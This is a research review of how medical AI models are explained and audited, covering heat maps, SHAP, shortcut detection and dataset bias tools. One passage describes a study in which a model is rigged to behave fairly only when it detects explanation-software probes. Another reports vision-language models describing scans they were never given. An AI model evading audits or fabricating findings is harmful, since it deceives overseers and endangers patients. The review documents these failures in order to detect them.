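| Fat cells mixed with tumour cells | Up | Up |

The researchers often saw very high scores for glandular tissue elsewhere, so the result for glands was not isolated. The result for lymphocytes was less clear, because many other areas with lymphocytes did get low scores. The explanation is therefore unreliable on this point rather than simply backwards. The result for fat was highly consistent, and in the researchers' example the score rose from 6 to 11.

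These experiments have two weaknesses. Moving a patch to the left adds tissue on one side and removes it from the other, so more than one thing changes at a time. The researchers also chose the locations by eye. That is fine for finding counterexamples, since a single good one refutes a general rule, but it can't show how often the rule holds.

To measure that, the researchers had GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, apply the explanation to patches without access to their scores. GPT-4o first described the tissue in a patch. It then used this description and an explanation to predict whether the risk model's score was high, medium-high, medium-low or low. The researchers merged these four answers into "high" and "low" and compared them with the real scores on 132 patches from 15 slides. They repeated the comparison on the patches with more extreme scores, where a correct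 explanation should lead to more accurate predictions.

They tried four explanations. The detailed one is the list above. The crude one has two rules: tumour cells raise the score and lymphocytes lower it. The inverted one reverses both rules. The nonsense one attributes high scores to camels and low scores to cows.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | AUROC, all 132 patches | AUROC, 81 more extreme | AUROC, 29 most extreme |
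|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
| Crude | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| Nonsense | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.11 |
| Inverted | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.11 ± 0.07 |

Here the AUROC measures how well GPT-4o's answers match the risk model, and has nothing to do with how well the risk model predicts survival. When there are only two possible answers, the formula becomes very simple:

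AUROC = ½ · (share of high-scoring patches called high + share of low-scoring patches called low)

An accuracy of 0.62 means that a reader with the detailed explanation gets about 62% of patches right, averaged over the two groups, where guessing would get 50%. The explanation is therefore weak for the typical patch. It does better on extreme patches, as the researchers expected, because it mostly concerns features that push the score far up or down.

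The inverted explanation is a clever control, because reversing the rules would have made no difference if GPT-4o had ignored the text and relied on its own idea of what a dangerous tumour looks like. The AUROC fell far below 0.5, so GPT-4o was following the text. The comparison with the nonsense explanation is less convincing. On all 132 patches, the detailed explanation scores 0.07 higher than the nonsense one, about the size of the combined uncertainty in the two figures. Patches from the same slide also resemble one another, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

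The crude explanation did as well as the detailed one, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suspect the question was too coarse. When fat mixes with tumour and the score goes from 6 to 11, both scores count as "high", and both explanations predict "high" because tumour is present. The sample was also too small to separate two decent explanations. Only about 8 of the 29 most extreme patches had low scores, so a different answer on one of those would move the AUROC by 0.06, three times the gap between the two explanations. The details may also be wrong, since the sliding patches contradicted two of them. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-4o may have missed the details in the images.

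The test can therefore show that an explanation has some predictive power, but not yet which of two plausible explanations is better. If the detailed explanation can lose most of its content without losing accuracy, then on this evidence it is easy to vary, which is a problem under the researchers' own second criterion. A sharper test would use many more slides and require predicting the actual score, or which of two tumour patches scores higher. Trained pathologists could also take the test instead of GPT-4o, much as the 26 ophthalmologists did for the sex signal in the retina.

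### Four questions that people ask of a model

Being able to predict a model's output shows only which features the model responds to. People may also want to know why those features are associated with the disease, why a patient got a certain score, and whether acting on the score would help. Contact between tumour and fat is a good example, because researchers know more about it than about almost any other feature found by a medical AI model.

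Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues first found the feature with a different model, in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021). According to the review *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer*, the researchers grouped patches that the model treated as similar and examined the group most strongly linked to high risk. It showed small clusters of tumour cells next to fat. Jiang and colleagues' model later highlighted fat invaded by tumour as well. So both models respond partly to tumour cells beside fat.

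It was much less clear why tumour cells beside fat were linked to early death. Wulczyn and colleagues suggested that fat in the bowel wall might be a sign of obesity or inflammatory bowel disease, that fat cells might help the cancer grow, or that the feature might only mark tumours with a ragged, invasive edge. They also warned that patients had received different treatments, which is hard to correct for in old records.

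Pathologists in Germany had meanwhile described a similar feature without using AI. Their marker requires tumour cells to touch fat cells directly, with no scar tissue or inflammation in between. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) checked how far the two overlap. Of 175 patches with the AI feature, 117 (66.9%) showed direct contact, while none of 125 patches without it did. Among 138 patients whose tumours lacked direct contact, survival was not significantly worse in the 45 who still had tumour cells near fat than in the rest. This suggests that "touching fat" is a slightly better description than "next to fat", although 45 patients are too few to rule out a modest effect of being near fat without touching it. Two genes that help cells take up and use fat, *FABP4* and *CD36*, were also more active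 in tumours with the AI feature.

The link between tumour contact with fat and survival looks solid. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven groups of patients, totalling 5,932 people. After adjustment for factors such as age and stage, patients whose tumours touched fat died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). All the studies used old records, and Reitsam was a lead author of three of the six that supplied the data, so studies by other groups would be useful. But even a perfect replication wouldn't establish the cause. Tumours that touch fat also tend to have weaker immune defences around them, and the researchers can't say whether the weaker defences come before the contact or result from it.

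Nor does any of this show why a particular patient got a particular score. The model averages over the whole slide, and the weights in that average differ from patch to patch. If the last step of the calculation is linear, the patient's score is

score = a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … + aₙyₙ

where each y is the score of one patch and the weights a add up to 1. Suppose a slide has ten patches, one with tumour touching fat that scores 11 and nine ordinary ones that score −2. With equal weights, the patient's score is −0.7, slightly below average. If half the weight falls on the patch with fat, the score is 4.5, well above average. Another patient might get 4.5 because of healthy glands, which the weights normally suppress but might not on a slide with little tumour. A doctor who knows the general explanation would assume that both patients had dangerous contact with fat.

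Deciding whether to act is harder still. In one population study, chemotherapy after surgery was followed by longer survival in patients whose tumours touched fat, and by little or no gain in the others. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and treatment was not assigned at random. Drugs that block *FABP4* have shrunk ovarian tumours in laboratory models. Reitsam and colleagues describe such findings as a source of hypotheses and call for prospective studies. A doctor who sees that a tumour touches fat can better estimate the patient's chances, but currently has no good evidence for changing the treatment.

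### Why explaining a prediction doesn't reveal causes

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue that this gap affects any model trained to find correlations, not just the example of fat and bowel cancer. Such a model reproduces patterns in its training data, so an accurate account of the model is a description of those patterns. They reserve the word "explanation" for statements about cause and effect, so they would not call this description an explanation. Their disagreement with Schirris and colleagues is mostly about the word, since both teams would accept that someone can know what a model responds to without knowing why it works.

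Carriero and colleagues demonstrate the point with simulated patients, because the true causes are then known. In the simulation, smoking raises blood pressure, which causes kidney disease. Diabetes also causes kidney disease, and it leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Older people are more likely to get kidney disease. Age and kidney disease both put people in hospital, and the model is given data only on hospital patients. The data include each patient's smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin use, but not diabetes.

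Trained on 20,000 of these patients, the model reached an AUROC of 0.80 on 100,000 new ones and was well calibrated. The researchers then used a common method, SHAP, which splits each prediction into a contribution from every input. The contributions were misleading as medical advice in three ways:

- Insulin had the strongest link to high risk, though it has no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. It stands in for diabetes. A patient who stopped taking it would get a lower score and probably become more ill.
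- Smoking contributed least, though it is a real cause. Once the model has a patient's blood pressure, smoking adds little information.
- Greater age lowered the predicted risk, though it raises the true risk.

The last of these is surprising, but easy to reproduce with made-up numbers. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 young people and 100 of every 1,000 old people have kidney disease. In both groups, half of those with the disease are in hospital. Among those without it, 1% of the young and 20% of the old are in hospital, because old people have many more other reasons to be there. The hospital then holds 10 young patients with kidney disease and about 10 without, so about half of its young patients have it. It holds 50 old patients with the disease and 180 without, so 22% of its old patients have it. Within the hospital, youth therefore predicts kidney disease, and a model used there should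 reflect that.

A doctor who checked whether this model made sense would see that age has the wrong sign and might reject a model that works. The asthma rule in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data also had the wrong sign, but the doctors were right to worry about it because the model was going to be used to decide who received care. An odd-looking feature is a reason to investigate how the data arose and how the hospital will use the score, but it doesn't by itself settle whether the model is faulty.

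Publishing a simpler model would not prevent this. Carriero and colleagues stress that readers can make the same mistake with an ordinary regression, even when they can see every coefficient. Researchers can build models that estimate the effect of a treatment, but the required assumptions usually hold for one variable at most. The simulation was designed to mislead, so it shows that accurate explanations of good models can lead to bad advice, but not how often this happens.

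### What developers, clinicians, patients and regulators need

Developers have the most use for an explanation in Schirris and colleagues' sense. Before the model reaches patients, they need to know what it responds to so that they can find any shortcuts it has learned and collect better data. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) lists checks that developers can make at that stage. Removing a feature that the explanation marks as important should change the prediction substantially. The explanations for two nearly identical patients should also be nearly identical.

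Clinicians are treating a particular patient, so they want to know why that patient got a given score and how far to trust it. Bakumenko and colleagues draw on interviews in which clinicians asked which variables had driven a prediction and, in intensive care, what change in the patient had triggered it. The clinicians also regarded a statement of the model's certainty as a kind of explanation. Strictly speaking it isn't one, since a model's confidence can be accurate even if no one knows what the model responds to. Their request still makes sense, because a doctor deciding whether to order a scan may get more help from a well-calibrated risk estimate of 8% than from a description of the textures the model relied on.

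Patients often ask why they are at risk and what they can do about it. As Carriero and colleagues point out, both are questions about causes, which a correlational model can't answer. A doctor can answer them from other medical knowledge, but should keep that answer separate from the model's reasons and should not present a list of SHAP contributions to a patient as a list of things to change. Patients also need some way to challenge a result, which depends more on the hospital's procedures than on the model.

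Regulators have to judge claims about a product they did not build, so they need evidence that someone else can check. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 studies of AI for tissue slides and considers what that evidence might include. It distinguishes whether a feature affects the model's prediction from whether the explanation makes medical sense to a pathologist. A convincing picture tends to obscure this difference. The healthy glands in the colorectal test affect the prediction but do not make medical sense as an explanation. A heat map centred on a tumour may make medical sense even if the model would give the same score with the tumour covered up.

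Innani and colleagues want developers to show both, and that explanations stay the same across hospitals, scanners and stains. Few of the studies they reviewed had done all three, and most had tested their explanations only on images from the hospital that supplied the training data. Innani and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for more evidence as the risk rises. Heat maps might be enough for software that only sorts slides for later review, while high-risk uses would need several methods and tests at several sites. That seems sensible, but the lowest-risk software would then come with measurements and no explanation.

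### A graded standard

These needs differ too much for a single pass mark, so grading explanations by the evidence behind them is more useful. The scale below is this report's own synthesis of the work above, and no regulator or professional body has adopted it. An explanation gets the highest grade for which it meets the criteria for that grade and every grade below it.

| Grade | What the developers have | What it is good for |
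|---|---|---|
| 0. No account | Performance figures only | Judging results on patients like those tested |
| 1. Measurement | Heat maps, feature scores or formulas, with no claim in plain language | Deciding where to look |
| 2. Testable claim | A plain-language statement that some observation could refute | Designing experiments |
| 3. Predicts outputs | The claim predicts the model's scores on unseen cases from the same sites, beats both a nonsense and a cruder rival, and changing the named feature changes the score | Finding shortcuts and anticipating errors at those sites |
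| 4. Predicts outputs on new sites | The same, at hospitals that played no part in forming the claim | Anticipating errors before the model moves to a new hospital |
| 5. Independent biological support | Grade 4, plus evidence obtained without the model that the feature is connected with the disease | Treating the signal as a candidate for new medical knowledge |

The texture-based explanation of REDMOD is at grade 1, because a radiologist could not use it to predict which scans the model will flag. The explanations that models recognize race from medical devices and sex from retinal vessels are at grade 2, because the studies behind them did not show that the models rely on those features.

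The tumour-and-fat account shows why the lower grades have to come first, because strong evidence that a feature matters in a disease does not show that it accounts for most of what a model does. The feature has some of the best biological support of any found by a model, but the full explanation of the colorectal model is still at grade 2. Two of its three tested parts failed on real tissue, and it did not beat a two-line rival. The claim about fat is closer to grade 3 because adding fat consistently raised the score, but nobody has measured how well fat alone predicts the scores of new patches.

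A grade should come with a measure of how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers, such as the AUROC between predicted and actual scores. An explanation might hold at ten hospitals but cover only one case in five, while the model relies on a shortcut in the other four. The last grade applies only to signals that are supposed to be biological. If the explanation is that the model detects rulers or metal tokens, it can reach grade 4 at most, and developers can act on it well before it gets there.

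## Do heat maps, feature scores and written reasons show what a model uses?

Few clinical models come with a plain-language claim that someone could test. Developers usually attach a post hoc explanation instead, meaning one produced after the model is finished. It tends to be a heat map for a scan and a list of feature scores for a patient record. Models that accept both images and text can also write out reasons for their answers. None of these is an adequate explanation by itself, but each could be useful if it were faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes and doesn't merely look plausible.

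### Heat maps

One of the most widely used heat maps in medical imaging is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2017). It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through many layers of small filters. The last of these layers holds a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to some pattern. In the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues, there are 1,024 grids of 7 × 7 cells. Grad-CAM turns the stack into one map:

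1. Run the image through the network and record Aₖ(i, j), the value of cell (i, j) in grid k.
2. Choose an output to explain, such as the pneumonia score y. For every cell, calculate the slope ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), which is how fast y would rise if the cell's value rose slightly.
3. Average the slopes over the Z cells of each grid, which gives one weight per grid: αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the grids using these weights and replace negative totals with zero: heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j)). Then stretch the result over the image.

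Suppose there are only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. A cell with the value 4 in the first grid and 1 in the second gets 2 − 0.3 = 1.7, so it shows up on the map. A cell with values 0 and 5 gets −1.5, which becomes zero. The second cell lowers the pneumonia score almost as much as the first raises it, but on the map it looks the same as empty background.

The averaging in step 3 can also mislead in networks with more layers after the grids. Slopes of +1 and −1 in two cells would average to zero, and the grid would disappear from the map even though both cells matter. The averaging does no harm in a network like Zech and colleagues', which averages each grid before the final weighted sum, because every cell of a grid then has the same slope. The stretching causes a different problem. Each cell of a 7 × 7 grid sits over one small square of the image but has received information from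 a much larger area, so a bright spot doesn't prove that the pixels underneath it mattered.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran a basic test of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned parameters of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change too. Grad-CAM maps did change, and so did plain gradient maps, which colour each pixel by how much a small change in it would affect the output. Maps from guided backpropagation, a method known for crisp pictures, hardly changed. They mostly traced the edges in the photograph, which would look reasonable to anyone who expected the network to respond to the object in it.

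Passing this test shows that a map depends on the model, but the map could still highlight the wrong regions.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven kinds of heat map with outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten findings. A separate group of radiologists also drew outlines, as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally came closest of the seven, but all of them did significantly worse than the benchmark group. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

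A poor match between a heat map and a radiologist's outline may be caused by either the map or the model, so it can't quite show that heat maps are unfaithful, though people often cite it as evidence of that. If a network detects collapsed lungs from the chest tube, a faithful map would highlight the tube and score badly against the outline of the lung. The poor match does show that a doctor shouldn't use the coloured region to locate the disease.

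Covering the region that a heat map highlights is a more direct check. When Gichoya and colleagues did this, their networks predicted race less accurately but still better than chance, so the maps had highlighted only part of the signal.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) notes that most researchers who use heat maps to look for shortcuts still inspect them by eye, one image at a time. They assume that a person could see the shortcut if the map pointed to it, but that assumption fails for a signal such as sex in a brain scan.

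### Feature scores

For models that use a table of patient facts, the usual explanation is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It relies on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Here the members are the model's n inputs, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The score of input i is

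φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much the expected output moves when input i is revealed, and average over all possible orders. With two inputs there are only two orders:

φ₁ = ½ · [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ · [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

With 40 inputs, each score is a sum over about 550 billion sets of inputs, so software approximates the sum or uses the model's structure to simplify the calculation.

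The formula doesn't define what it means for an input to be unknown. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software has to fill it in with values from other patients. Of the two common methods, the interventional version draws these values from all patients, while the conditional version draws them only from patients who match this one on the known inputs.

A hypothetical hospital database records diabetes in two columns, A and B, which always agree. A model that reads only column A predicts a 30% risk of kidney disease for people with diabetes and 10% for everyone else. Half the patients have diabetes, so the average prediction is 20%. Feature scores for a patient with diabetes would divide up the 10 percentage points between that patient's prediction and the average.

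| Columns known | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| A only | 30% | 30% |
| B only | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |
| **Score for A** | **10 points** | **5 points** |
| **Score for B** | **0 points** | **5 points** |

The versions differ only in the third row. If we know that B is "diabetes" and fill in A from all patients, half of whom have diabetes, the expected output stays at 20%. If we fill in A only from patients whose B is "diabetes", all of whom have diabetes, the expected output is 30%.

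The interventional score shows which inputs would change the prediction if someone altered them, and column B would not. The conditional score measures how much knowing an input reveals about the prediction, and by that measure B is as informative as A. Both are correct, and both sets of scores add up to 10, so the total won't reveal which version a report has used. A developer who wants to know what a model uses needs the interventional version.

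But even that version can be falsely reassuring about hidden signals. Suppose column B is the patient's race and column A is a postcode that stands in for it. Race gets a score of zero, although the model's predictions differ between racial groups just as much as if it had used race directly. The conditional version would give race a high score, but it would do the same if the postcode mattered only because of air pollution. Neither version can distinguish these cases, because SHAP scores don't reveal causes.

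The interventional version has another weakness. Filling in A without regard to B creates impossible patients, who have diabetes in one column but not in the other. The model never saw such patients in training, so its output for them may be arbitrary. The output may also be deliberately misleading. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a developer can build a model that discriminates by race on real people but switches to a harmless rule when it detects the artificial cases created by the explanation software. The scores then show only the harmless rule. Hospitals that buy a model whose workings are secret therefore have reason to be careful with scores supplied by the seller.

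### Written reasons

Vision-language models accept images and text and reply in text. When asked about a chest X-ray, they can name a diagnosis and list the findings that support it. This is the most readable kind of explanation, and the one readers can most easily mistake for a description of how the model reached its answer.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the image is missing. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, birds and licence plates. They sent the questions with no image and no hint that one was missing. A reply counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, classified the replies. They tested 12 models, including variants of the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude families, according to Live Science's *AI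 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*.

All the models produced mirages, at an average rate of over 60%. Adding a common instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. Gemini-3-Pro reported a stroke in the left side of the brain when it had been given no scan. For the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with correct textbook detail.

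The mirage rate depends heavily on the model and the wording. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked newer models about missing chest X-rays, brain scans and skin images while varying the patient's stated age, sex and race. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of about 11,700 replies and declined in the rest, according to Sapio (2026), in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*. Changing "skin mole" to "skin lesion" removed the effect for Claude but not for GPT-5.4. Sorting replies automatically may also inflate some figures. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), two automated judges overestimated the overall mirage rate compared with human labels, although Asadi and colleagues used a different judge.

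A lower rate helps patients, but it doesn't make the written reasons evidence of what a model used. If a model can write a convincing description of a scan it was never given, a convincing description can't show that it used the scan. Asadi and colleagues demonstrated this more clearly by training a small text-only model on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote justifications comparable to the reference ones, and some were indistinguishable from them. It relied on patterns in how the questions were written, which radiologists had no reason to study.

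None of this proves that models ignore images when they have them. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six standard tests with and without the images, and found that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without them. These percentages make the models seem less dependent on images than they are, because they include lucky guesses. On a yes/no test, a model that scores 75% with images could guess at random without them and still keep 67% of its accuracy. On one medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and about 44% without, a ratio of 67%. Random guessing would score 20%, so without images the model kept only about half of its advantage over guessing (about 24 of 45.5 percentage points).

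*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66% right with the pictures and 38% without them, while random guessing would get 20%. GPT-4o, an older model, got only 3% right without the pictures because it usually refused to answer, which would be the right response in a clinic.

Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and swapped each picture for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. They take this as a sign that the model had memorised which answers go with which pictures, though they acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder. A model that ignored the picture would have kept giving its old answers and scored close to zero, not 52%, so the new pictures evidently changed many of GPT-5's answers. The model seems to use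 both the picture and the text, but how much it relies on each varies from question to question, and its written reasons don't show this.

Occasionally a written reason does name the real cue. In Vohra's study, Claude diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in a 32-year-old Black woman whose X-ray was missing, and wrote "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern." We know that demographics mattered because Vohra changed them and the diagnoses changed. Without that experiment, the sentence would have been no more trustworthy than the description of the stroke. Some replies mentioned the missing image in the prose but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. Hospital software that reads only that field would pass on the disease without the warning.

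### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Before deployment, the most dangerous shortcut is one that no one has thought of, since developers can test for the others. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. They ask whether she could find this out from the explanations.

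To answer this, the researchers needed models with known shortcuts. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a text tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that each model used its signal, they added the signal to images the model had not assigned to that class and counted how many predictions switched to it. They classed a model as reliant on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three signals.

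The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. The numbers measure how similar two heat maps look, where 1 means identical, 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar and 0.2 to 0.4 means weakly similar.

| Heat map | Match to the tag, in a model that uses it | Match to the tag, in a model that ignores it | Match between the two models' maps when no tag is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
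| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

If the engineer inspects an X-ray with a tag, the map will highlight the tag, but it will also partly highlight the tag for a model that ignores it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better for the model that ignored it (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71), so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. When the shortcut was a blurred background, no heat map reliably showed that the model relied on it, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

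The last column covers the case where the engineer sees only ordinary X-rays without tags. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning here. That is clearly right for guided backpropagation, because the faulty model and the normal one produce very similar maps. The other three methods do produce different maps for the two models, but the engineer has no normal model to compare hers with, and maps from two sound networks trained separately might differ as much.

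The team also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures whether a prediction depends on a concept that the user illustrates with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but it missed the blur. When the team tested only ordinary medical concepts, the faulty model looked normal. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It helped only when the user knew the signal and chose an image that contained it.

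Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. Without a warning, people who saw only a faulty model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4, and people who also saw explanations gave it 3. Only people who had both a warning and concept activation rejected it, with a median of 2. Clinicians judging a medical model might behave differently.

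Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the information is in the explanations even if people can't see it. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a classifier to identify, from one explanation, which kind of network it came from. On new networks, the classifier was right for 72–83% of heat maps, depending on the shortcut, and for 80–89% of the lists of influential training images, compared with 50% by chance. It was often right even for pictures that didn't contain the shortcut.

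This is good evidence that heat maps contain information that people miss. The method can't yet find an unsuspected shortcut, because the classifier learned from 140 networks whose faults were known and which had the same shortcut as the networks it was tested on. A hospital that has one model and doesn't know what might be wrong with it has no such examples for training a classifier.

Post hoc explanations are easier to defend when the developer has a specific suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues themselves advise using heat maps to confirm that a model relies on a visible shortcut, on images that contain the shortcut and for the class it is thought to predict. Achara and colleagues have extended this approach to signals that people can't see. Suppose one sex had more cases of fluid around the lungs in a model's training data, and the developer worries that the model relies on the patient's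 sex to detect the fluid. The developer trains two more networks, one to detect the fluid from data in which both sexes have it equally often, and one to predict sex. Software divides every X-ray into regions and ranks them by how bright they are on the heat maps from each of the three networks. If the suspect model's ranking is more similar to the sex network's than the balanced model's ranking is, that supports the suspicion.

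Achara and colleagues report that their measure rose as they strengthened the link between sex and disease in the training data, for both chest X-rays and brain scans. Dimming the regions it identified also improved accuracy in the group for which the model had performed worst. The researchers were testing their own method, and they call the evidence correlational because two networks can attend to the same region for different reasons.

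The method also needs a record of each patient's sex, and the developer has to think of checking for it. If the developer finds no sign that the model uses sex, that reveals little about whether it uses the scanner, the department or the tag in the corner. The developer would have to repeat the comparison for each.

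## Can experiments on a model identify its signal?

Checking suspected shortcuts one at a time is slow, so developers need a way to decide which to check first. An attribute such as the scanner can become a shortcut only if it is associated with the label and can be inferred from the input. Both are properties of the dataset, so developers can start prioritizing by measuring them before training a model.

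### Auditing the data

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a procedure that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed. G-AUDIT gives two scores to every attribute that a dataset records, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph.

The utility of an attribute A is how much it reveals about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

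Here H is entropy, −Σ p · log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. The two invented hospitals in the pneumonia example have 1,000 X-rays each, and 16% of the 2,000 show pneumonia, which gives an entropy of 0.63 bits. Once we know the hospital, the rate is either 30% or 2%, and the average entropy falls to 0.51 bits. The hospital therefore has a utility of 0.12 bits, about a fifth of the original uncertainty.

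Detectability is how well a model could infer the attribute from the input. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute, collect its predictions on held-out images, and calculate how much these reveal about the true value. But if one clinic photographs mostly melanomas, a network could guess the clinic by recognising melanoma, even if the images contain no other sign of the clinic. G-AUDIT avoids this by training one attribute predictor on the malignant images and another on the benign ones.

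The researchers applied the procedure to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out images with missing attributes. The label was malignant or benign. Both scores are adjusted for chance and for the number of categories, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.12 bits above.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
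| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the dimensions of the image file scored highest on both measures, although someone auditing this collection for bias would probably have started with age, sex and skin colour. The result for dimensions is surprising because the team had resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels before training the predictors. The original size must have left some other trace, and the researchers suggest that it is a proxy for the camera or the clinic.

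Skin colour has zero utility in this collection, which means it doesn't help to predict whether a lesion is malignant. A model would therefore gain nothing by using it as a shortcut. The model could still be less accurate on dark skin, but utility doesn't measure that.

The team also estimated how much a utility as small as 0.05 could harm a classifier's performance. They stamped an artificial mark on the images, controlled how strongly it was associated with malignancy, and trained a classifier. They then tested the classifier on images where the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. For a mark as useful as the year or the image size, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because a new clinic is more likely to lack the association than to reverse it.

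The same procedure works on text and tables. In doctors' notes, the clinical specialty was more informative than the patient's race or sex about two of the three kinds of stigmatising language the team studied. In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Such a gap could reflect how worried the staff were about the patient.

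There is some evidence that high scores identify real dangers. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version for images only, planted artificial marks in medical images and trained hundreds of models. Its screen reliably identified the marks that biased the models, including nearly imperceptible ones.

Even so, a high score is only a reason to investigate. Age has some utility for predicting skin cancer because older people get it more often, and a doctor would want a model to take that into account. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which attributes are legitimate. The procedure can also test only attributes that are recorded in the dataset. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would have automatically found shortcuts that earlier researchers found by hand, such as the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, but it could have done so only if someone had recorded which patients had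 a tube.

### Changing the image

A data audit shows only what a model could have learned, so researchers test what it did learn by changing the input and checking whether the prediction changes. The cleanest way is to photograph the same subject before and after a physical change. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a group that photographed skin lesions before and after drawing on the skin with gentian violet, the ink in surgical markers. The group found that a skin-cancer system approved in Europe was responding partly to the ink.

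Doctors can't redraw a patient's moles, so for most attributes researchers use an image generator to make counterfactual images. DeGrave and his colleagues audited five systems that detect melanoma, including two smartphone apps, in a study that Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) describes for general readers. They worked as follows:

1. Train a generator alongside the system under study. It learns to alter a photograph so that the result looks real, stays close to the original, and gets a different prediction from the system.
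2. For each photograph, produce one version that the system calls benign and one that it calls malignant.
3. Discard pairs that fail to get the intended predictions or contain visible flaws.
4. Show the remaining pairs, in random order, to two dermatologists who don't know which version is which. Each says which image looks more like melanoma and lists the differences.
5. Count how often each difference appears, and on which side.

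Comparing the two versions guards against a generator that changes every image in the same way, such as by slightly blurring it. The blur would appear in both images, so the dermatologists would not list it as a difference. DeGrave also changed an existing generator so that it learned to alter only attributes that moved the prediction in the intended direction. The older design sometimes altered irrelevant attributes too, so a difference between the images would have been weak evidence that the classifier relied on that attribute.

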